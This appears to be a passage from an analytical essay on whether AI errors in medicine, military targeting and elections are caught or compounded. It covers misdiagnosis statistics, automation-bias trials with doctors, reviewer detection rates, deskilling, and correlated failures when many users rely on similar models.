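People can also start using a newly deployed AI feature quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, since users didn't have to change their habits. A supplier of hospital records software could similarly make AI use the default by placing an AI summary at the top of every patient's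 file.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, citing its secrecy and "unique dynamics", so the military figures don't directly contradict them. But the exclusion leaves out one of the most dangerous uses of AI. Secrecy keeps out independent auditors, people under attack can rarely sue, and competition with an enemy rewards speed. Most of the checks the essay describes in civilian life are therefore weak or missing in the military, and the essay gives little reason to expect armed forces to absorb errors well.

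### What would count against the view

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people at predicting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they have underestimated AI's abilities at these tasks, hospitals might still catch and correct its mistakes.

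Fast adoption in consequential work would be more damaging to the view, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate a key metric. If staff now act on AI outputs without checking them independently in a few per cent of diagnoses or benefit decisions, and within two years do so in most, the main brake will have failed. For this test to be fair, someone has to list the consequential decisions in advance. Otherwise, defenders of the view could call whatever spread quickly mundane. It would also count against the view if careless suppliers kept taking customers from careful ones, or if hospitals kept making an error that another hospital had already made public.

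Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found a gap between AI agents' accuracy and their reliability. If buyers notice this gap, they will hold back, as the view predicts. It would count against the view if organisations gave agents consequential work because of high accuracy scores, before anyone had measured how unpredictably the agents fail.

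## The view that human error is the larger danger

A hospital that waits for better evidence before adopting AI still relies on doctors, who also make mistakes. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, bases his case for medical AI on this point. In a January 2026 New York Times op-ed, he told readers to stop worrying and let AI help save their lives (Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care*, 2026). In the op-ed, which the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2026) reposted, he uses an old saying, "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." He thinks the alternative is a health system that already fails too many patients.

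Wachter wants rules to ensure that AI tools for diagnosis and psychotherapy are accurate, but he argues that delay also harms patients. If a program would have spotted a stroke that a tired doctor missed, the hospital's decision not to use it harmed the patient, though nobody will ever count her as a victim of the delay.

According to Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla went further, arguing in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, or even than doctors working with AI. Ranji calls this a bold prediction and urges caution. Both arguments depend on how often people make mistakes, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

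### Misdiagnosis

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because doctors miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and about 371,000 of the 795,000 are deaths. The figures on disease date from 2012 to 2014, well before doctors could consult AI chatbots.

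The researchers multiplied the number of people who get each disease by the share who suffer serious harm from a misdiagnosis. About 952,000 Americans a year had a stroke. Doctors missed an estimated 17.5% of these strokes, or 166,000, and 94,000 patients died or became disabled as a result. The miss rate was only 1.5% for heart attacks but 62% for spinal abscesses. The researchers repeated the calculation for 15 diseases, then scaled it up to all the others. On average, doctors missed about 11% of cases of the vascular diseases, infections and cancers in the study, and about 4% of all patients with these diseases suffered serious harm as a result.

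The weakest number in this calculation is the share of errors that lead to serious harm. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), published in the same journal as the study, points out that this share rests on five earlier studies, with 374 deaths or permanent disabilities among 1,216 errors. Two of those studies asked doctors to recall a mistake, and people probably remember the terrible ones best. A patient whose doctor missed a cancer might also have died with a prompt diagnosis, and without a control group nobody can tell how often that happens. Marang-van de Mheen and her co-authors prefer the study's more conservative estimate of 549,000, and would say that errors contributed to these harms, not that they caused them.

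Newman-Toker also led a 2022 report on emergency departments for a US government agency, which caused a much angrier dispute. The report estimated that 0.2% of visits end in death from misdiagnosis, or about 260,000 deaths a year. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) traced that rate to one small study in which a single patient had died. The statistical uncertainty ran from 6,500 deaths to 1.4 million, a range that Newman-Toker's team called "implausibly wide" and replaced with a narrower one. The team later cited two other studies and autopsy data to support its figure, according to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* favored studies of emergency patients that found death rates between zero and 0.0074%, which would mean fewer than 10,000 deaths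 a year. ACEP Now is a magazine for emergency physicians, who have an interest in the lower number, but a rate based on one death is very weak evidence.

In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger sample of 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of older Americans with one of ten dangerous conditions. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits had nothing to do with the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which similar people visit anyway. That left 3.2% as possible misdiagnoses. Among the patients sent home earlier, 15.7% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The difference is small, but the study can't include anyone who went home and died before reaching a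 hospital again.

Errors of every kind may cause about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year in the United States. That estimate is based on the judgment of physicians who reviewed the records of patients who had died and found about 3% of the deaths preventable. Benjamin Rodwin, who led the analysis, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the records came from Canada and Europe and that more direct American studies were still needed.

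These estimates cover different patients and count different things, so they can't be combined into one error rate for doctors. Even by the low estimates, doctors make enough errors for a program to help. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a review of 347 patients' records in Swiss hospitals, found a diagnostic error in 52 cases. In 40 of them, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. A program that only listed possible diagnoses might have prompted some of those doctors to reconsider.

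### Strikes on the wrong people

Armed forces also killed civilians by mistake before AI was in wide use. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believing it was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the charity that ran the hospital, had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its database of places not to strike. But the crew had no ready access to the database, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. MSF staff began calling US officials 11 minutes after the firing started, and the firing continued for another 19 minutes. Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later put the number at 42.

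The investigators blamed human errors, along with fatigue and equipment and procedural failures. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) still wanted to know how the description of the intended target had matched the hospital and whether anyone on the ground could see it.

American analysts watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for eight hours on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a bomber had attacked the airport with explosives in a computer bag. When Ahmadi stopped at a suspected Islamic State site and someone handed over a computer bag, the analysts took it as a sign of another attack. The drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike, called it an honest mistake and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Just Security's *Reexamining the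 Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that a drone strike is a complex analytic operation, unlike a frightened guard's decision to shoot at a speeding car.

The Kabul strike is a good example for defenders of AI. The strike team was following several threats and vehicles at once, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought the failure was probably in correlating the intelligence. Software can compare many streams of data quickly and doesn't get tired. Former officials similarly say that people at Minab missed what AI might have caught. Still, a program that had learned to treat computer bags as suspicious could have made the Kabul analysts even more confident.

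Kunduz supports the defenders less well. The crew needed the list of protected sites, and CENTCOM (2016) says that the military has since loaded it into aircraft systems before take-off, which requires no AI. If AI should be compared with the alternatives, those include people with better procedures as well as people working as they do now.

### Election mistakes

Election offices make ordinary mistakes too. In 2000, an official in Palm Beach County, Florida, spread the presidential candidates over two facing ballot pages so that she could use larger type for older voters. Political scientists later estimated that the layout led more than 2,000 people to vote for Pat Buchanan when they meant to choose Al Gore, who lost Florida by 537 votes. In 2012, the election office of Maricopa County, Arizona, handed out some documents with the right election date in English and the wrong one in Spanish.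 In 2020, a printer working for New York City's election board put the wrong names on return envelopes for up to 100,000 Brooklyn voters, and the board had to send new ballots.

Campaigners also make mistakes. In 2011, the political group Americans for Prosperity sent some Wisconsin voters absentee ballot forms with a return date two days after their election. The group called it a printing mistake, though opponents suspected a trick. A chatbot that gave voters the wrong date would add to a problem that already exists, but these cases provide no human error rate to compare with the chatbot's.

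### The argument in numbers

In the formula for harm, a lower error rate reduces harm proportionally if the number of decisions and the other terms stay the same. Among 1,000 patients with a dangerous disease, at Newman-Toker's average rates, doctors miss the disease in 111, and 44 die or become disabled as a result. If a program missed 80 and its mistakes were no worse, about 32 patients would come to serious harm. A hospital that refused the program because it still makes mistakes would be accepting about 12 avoidable deaths or disabilities.

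The logic is sound, but it assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as human errors and no more severe. Critics add that the same error may affect many users, that people may make more decisions when each takes less effort, and that responsibility may become harder to assign.

A second opinion is less useful when it shares the errors of the first. If two doctors each miss 10% of tumours, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of tumours get past both. A program that misses 5% misses half as many as either doctor. But if a second clinic uses the same program on the same scan, it will probably get the same answer, and 5% still get through. Real doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, since they read the same textbooks and find the same tumours hard to see, so asking two of them helps less than this example suggests.

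Making more decisions can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an office makes 100 decisions with a 5% error rate, which gives 5 errors. It then buys a program with a 2% error rate and, because each decision now costs less, makes 1,000 decisions, which gives 20 errors. The office would make more errors than before if it used the program for more than 250 decisions.

Whether the extra decisions are harmful depends on what would have happened without them. If the program reads 900 scans for patients who could never have seen a radiologist, it will find tumours that nobody would have looked for, although its false alarms will send some healthy people for needless treatment. If an army uses the program to approve 900 more strikes, the 18 wrong ones will hit people it would otherwise have left alone. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026)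 compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. He concedes that automation allows more strikes and could therefore produce deadly errors at scale. This weakens the comparison, because people with safer cars don't usually drive ten times as far.

Responsibility affects how soon people fix a fault. After Kunduz, investigators identified 16 service members for possible discipline, and commanders removed one officer from command and retrained others. With AI, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the harm. Wachter told Health Populi that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello had asked whether it is fair to sue a doctor who trusted a program that had been right the last 20 times. Blaming only the doctor gives the developer less reason to improve the program, while blaming nobody leaves the injured patient without compensation.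 But human responsibility is often weak too. According to The Intercept (2021), Said's report on Kabul did not recommend criminal discipline for anyone. Lawmakers could also make developers share the liability, so this objection is easier to answer than the one about volume.

### Comparisons that would settle it

In medicine, researchers can randomly assign patients to a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or AI under close supervision, and then count missed diseases, false alarms and deaths. The correct diagnosis usually becomes clear in time, so they can tell who was right. Such a trial tests the doctor and the program together, so it also captures any loss of vigilance. If researchers instead assign whole hospitals and count harms among everyone those hospitals serve, they can also measure the effect of volume.

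A trial needs far more patients to detect a fall in serious harm than a fall in errors. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that serious harm occurs in about 0.08% of visits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate, researchers would need roughly 270,000 visits in each group. To detect the same proportional fall in missed strokes, from 17.5% to about 13%, they would need only about 1,000 stroke patients in each group. Trials can therefore show fairly quickly whether AI reduces errors, but they will take much longer to show whether it saves lives. Even a large trial may miss a rare fault that affects every hospital at once.

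For elections, researchers could ask chatbots and election office phone staff the same few hundred questions about deadlines, polling places and identification, and check the answers against the law. They would also need to know how many people ask each source, and where chatbot users would have looked otherwise. A campaign could check its own leaflets in the same way, comparing drafts by staff with drafts by AI.

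An army can hardly run such a trial. Few commanders would choose at random which real targets get the better check, and a strike can't be repeated with the other method. The larger problem is that the army often doesn't learn whether it was right. The enemy may control the site, the people killed can't identify themselves, and the evidence may stay secret, as the full report on Kabul has, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Investigations such as those of Kunduz and Kabul begin with strikes already known to have gone wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for all strikes.

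The best substitute is to give analysts old cases whose answers are now known, including some involving schools and hospitals, and have one group work with AI and another without it. The test has to copy the time pressure of a real strike. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports Said telling reporters that he had weeks to study the Kabul data, while the strike team had hours. Such a test could show which group makes fewer mistakes per target. To learn whether AI reduces civilian deaths, an army would also have to report how many more targets it strikes with the software.

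## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Researchers have tested doctors by giving them AI advice with known errors and recording how they responded. The three views differ on how many errors reviewers catch, so the results are relevant to all of them.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points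 after statistical adjustment. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three faulty ones was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the other group got about 62% of the faulty ones right.

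Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy even more in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study of 27 radiologists by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists graded mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

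*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians' responses to errors the program made on its own, rather than planted ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the program's answer and the medical texts it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This supports the view that human error is the larger danger, provided that the 23 new mistakes were no more serious than the 110 they corrected. But when a physician was right at first and the program was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

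A trial in critical care gives more reason for optimism. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US physicians how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients in difficult sepsis cases. The AI system had done well on past patients overall but worse on complex ones like these. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in 31.8%.

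The improvement over unaided physicians wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the system helped. But it does show that physicians can limit the damage from poor advice. They often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as one with a little more or less fluid, and this usually worked better than the recommendation. However, seeing a recommendation also made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, by about as much when the recommendation was poor as when it was good.

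A physician can also avoid a wrong recommendation without realising that the system is faulty. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read neurocritical care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice wasn't steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Because the researchers designed the advice to mislead, 49.4% is a poor guide to how often unintentional AI errors would lead to harmful decisions. The low detection rate still matters, because faults that physicians don't notice take longer to correct. A physician who rejects the advice only because she prefers another treatment won't report a fault, so the system keeps giving her colleagues the same advice.

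### Errors in discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with real patients in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an AI model and reviewed by a doctor. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The model itself had again made the errors.

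Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 additions that had no support in the records (82%), but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice an invented symptom. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because it is usually a real medical term. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. None of the errors left in the final records was rated seriously consequential, so the trial is better evidence of which errors doctors miss than of how many patients those errors hurt.

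Errors can get through even when a reviewer notices them. In 2025, a healthy man in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable heart disease and diabetes. According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. A nurse found the mistake at a routine blood test the day after the letter came.

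Doctors can also make a good AI draft slightly worse by editing it. In a study described in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six South Korean emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI. The AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. Notes the physicians wrote without AI scored 4.03.

### Tests with military tasks

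Experiments on military decisions are rarer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore make an operator overconfident in AI. The trained physicians in Pakistan also followed faulty advice, but that trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether their training helped.

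Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain the difference, but they also took the test in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, so they had had more time to get used to AI. Identifying aircraft on a screen also does not test the problem at Minab, where the reviewers had an outdated record.

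Reviewers can also err by rejecting a correct output. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Physicians in the dermatology study made a milder version of this mistake. In 61 of the 171 cases where a physician began with a wrong answer and the program offered the right one, the physician did not adopt it. Teaching reviewers to distrust every output would therefore also cause harm.

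### Why reviewers miss errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage scans for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Wrong advice was common in the trials on doctors, so the participants may have been more alert than they would be on a ward where the program is nearly always right.

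Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports the earlier worry that a more accurate program makes reviewers relax, but it doesn't show that halving the error rate would halve the detection rate, as it did in the invented example.

Reviewers have limited attention as well as limited time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that attributes overreliance partly to how people divide their attention. A doctor with five urgent tasks will probably spend less effort on the one that a machine seems to be handling. In the South Korean study, AI help cut the median time for writing a note from 69.5 seconds to 32, which left little time to check anything.

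Time pressure may affect the size of reviewers' mistakes more than their number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29. Under time pressure, the 7% rate stayed the same, but the experts' estimates seemed to be further off.

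Chatbots also explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the answers more believable. A radiologist who sees only a coloured box on a scan has to work out for herself what it might mean, while a chatbot's wrong diagnosis may come with three paragraphs of good medical reasoning, most of it true.

Checking an answer against its sources should help, but the program usually chooses the sources. In 48 cases in the dermatology study, the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the program, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the convincing citations. Physicians may have found citations convincing mostly on harder questions, where they were already less sure of their answers.

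Reviewers may also fear the consequences of overriding a machine. Suppose a program recommends sending a patient home. The doctor can agree with one click, but to disagree she must write a justification and find a bed. If she agrees and the patient dies, she can say she followed the program's recommendation, and people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. These experiments test such pressures poorly because participants can't be sued over an invented case. Feeling judged sometimes makes people more careful, though. One physician told Sivaraman and colleagues that the AI advice prompted more thought because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

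### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to recognise an error, and routine use of AI may weaken that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. If skill loss caused the whole difference, doctors working without AI would find growths in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

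But the study can't establish the cause. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to AI-assisted examinations, so doctors may have used the program for those who seemed more likely to have growths. The centres also became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4%, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

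A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. It could also test whether doctors who lost skill regain it after a few weeks. Regaining it may be harder if they still trust the program, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

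### What raises the detection rate

The evidence for having reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI output is weaker than one might expect. The dermatology physicians and the experts who counted tumour cells all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed AI alone. Recording a first answer is still useful because it shows where the doctor and the AI disagree, and a hospital can send those cases to another doctor.

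Warnings about particular answers have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since they saw both the test accuracy and the ratings, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also help less when all the models make the same error.

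Explanations have done little to help clinicians catch AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether physicians would think more independently if they saw several treatments to consider or a list of treatments to avoid. Neither format led to better decisions than working without AI, and the list of treatments to avoid led to significantly worse decisions than a single recommendation.

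Managers could also plant test errors, as airports do when they insert fictional weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses of rare targets. A hospital could plant errors in AI outputs, as long as it removed every one before anyone treated a patient. The errors would have to be believable, or staff would become good at catching only absurd ones.

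### What a second reviewer adds

A hospital or an army can also add a second reviewer. As with the two doctors looking for tumours, independent misses multiply, so if each reviewer catches 80% of errors, only 4% get past both. The general rule, which also covers misses that aren't independent, is:

errors that pass = share the first reviewer misses × share of those the second also misses

If both reviewers trust the same wrong record, the second may miss every error that the first missed, and up to 20% of all errors get through. Close to 100% of the errors that come from that record may get through.

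Even with separate records, both reviewers may find the same errors hard to spot. Doctors in the discharge trial caught 24 of the 44 errors described above, or 55%. If two such doctors checked every draft and their misses were unrelated, about 21% of errors would get past both. But each doctor would miss 73% of the wrong abbreviations, so 53% of those would get past both, compared with only 3% of the unsupported additions. If the two kinds were equally common, 28% of all errors would get past both doctors.

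People may also take less care when they know that somebody else will check. Two independent reviewers who each catch 50% of errors let 25% through, while a single reviewer who catches 80% lets 20% through. Each of the two has to catch more than about 55% for the pair to do better. Colleagues influence one another too. In a simulation of intensive care, an experimenter playing a bedside nurse influenced a few physicians to accept unsafe AI recommendations. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if she doesn't know the first one's verdict and works from different evidence, such as a new satellite image instead of the old database entry.

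### Measuring detection in practice

Hospitals that use AI rarely publish the figures needed to calculate what share of its errors reviewers catch. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians tried AI-drafted discharge summaries for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25% and inaccuracies in 20%. These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed, so they don't show whether the physicians caught most of the errors.

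A low rate of harm doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers catch AI errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI output in only 0.6% of observations. That is good for patients, but if a program is wrong in 0.6% of cases, the figure will be that low even if pathologists accept every error.

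To measure properly how often reviewers catch AI errors, a hospital would have to keep each AI output as the reviewer first saw it, along with her decision and the time she took. Specialists who had seen neither the output nor the decision would then examine a random sample of these cases, including those where the reviewer changed nothing. They would work from the original scans and later check their conclusions against what happened to the patients. If 2% of outputs are wrong, they would need to examine about 5,000 cases to find 100 errors, which is enough to estimate a detection rate near 80% to within about eight percentage points.

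Repeating the audit each year would show whether reviewers become less careful as the program improves. An army could run a similar audit on both approved and rejected targets, provided the auditors had fresh imagery and didn't rely on the database the original reviewers used.

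## Do AI errors stay separate or strike together?

A hospital that knows how often its own reviewers miss AI errors still can't tell whether other hospitals are making the same errors on the same day. If it is the only one affected, it can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but that doesn't help if the neighbour uses the same faulty program.

### Why the average says little about the worst year

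If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year, an average of ten will have one each year. If the failures are independent, the number stays close to ten. It would exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500, and it is practically impossible for all 1,000 hospitals to have a failure in the same year. If one shared fault causes every failure, the average is still ten, but each year there is a 99% chance that no hospital has a failure and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

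Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two hospitals' failures, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the hospitals always fail together. For *n* hospitals that each fail with probability *p*, the variance in the number of failures is:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures. The brackets add the effect of correlation between pairs of hospitals. Since 1,000 hospitals form almost 500,000 pairs, even a weak correlation increases the variance substantially. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 32 when ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, the failure rate fluctuates as much as it would among only ten independent hospitals.

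Even the standard deviation doesn't determine how bad the worst year can be. In one possible world, a fault makes roughly 109 of 1,000 hospitals fail together about once in 11 years, and none fail in other years. In another, about nine hospitals fail separately in a normal year, but there is also a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail. Both worlds average ten failures a year, with a ρ of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32, yet the worst year is about nine times as bad in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general rule that, with three or more systems, the correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail together.

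### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

A monoculture is a field in which most users depend on one system or a few similar ones. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a separate ranking would have given her another chance.

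For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Suppose also that ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula that makes larger departures from the true order less likely. Human rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm then gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, there is a 12.7% chance that neither hires the best candidate, compared with 11.6% if both rely on people. The average combined value of the two hires falls from 4.48 points to 4.47.

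That is a tiny loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the total loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to pose a grave risk there. The result depends on employers competing for the same candidates. Two hospitals can both diagnose the same patient correctly, so the result applies less to medicine than to hiring.

### The same people rejected everywhere

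A shared algorithm could also shut the same people out of every opportunity. Firm after firm rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently lowered his score because of a mental health condition. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have made this kind of exclusion the best-known objection to monoculture.

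In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that sharing an algorithm usually doesn't change the number of jobs. A candidate ranked second at one firm may be ranked first at the next, because the top candidate has already taken a job. With three equally promising candidates and two jobs, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

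The reply works less well where no quota exists. A doctor can diagnose every patient who has cancer, and a benefits office can usually pay everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, an applicant would have a better chance with varied algorithms. The same is true of second opinions on a scan, if the programs are about equally accurate. But varied programs could also give healthy patients more chances of a false alarm.

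However, using different models may not provide enough variety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

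### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder test, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

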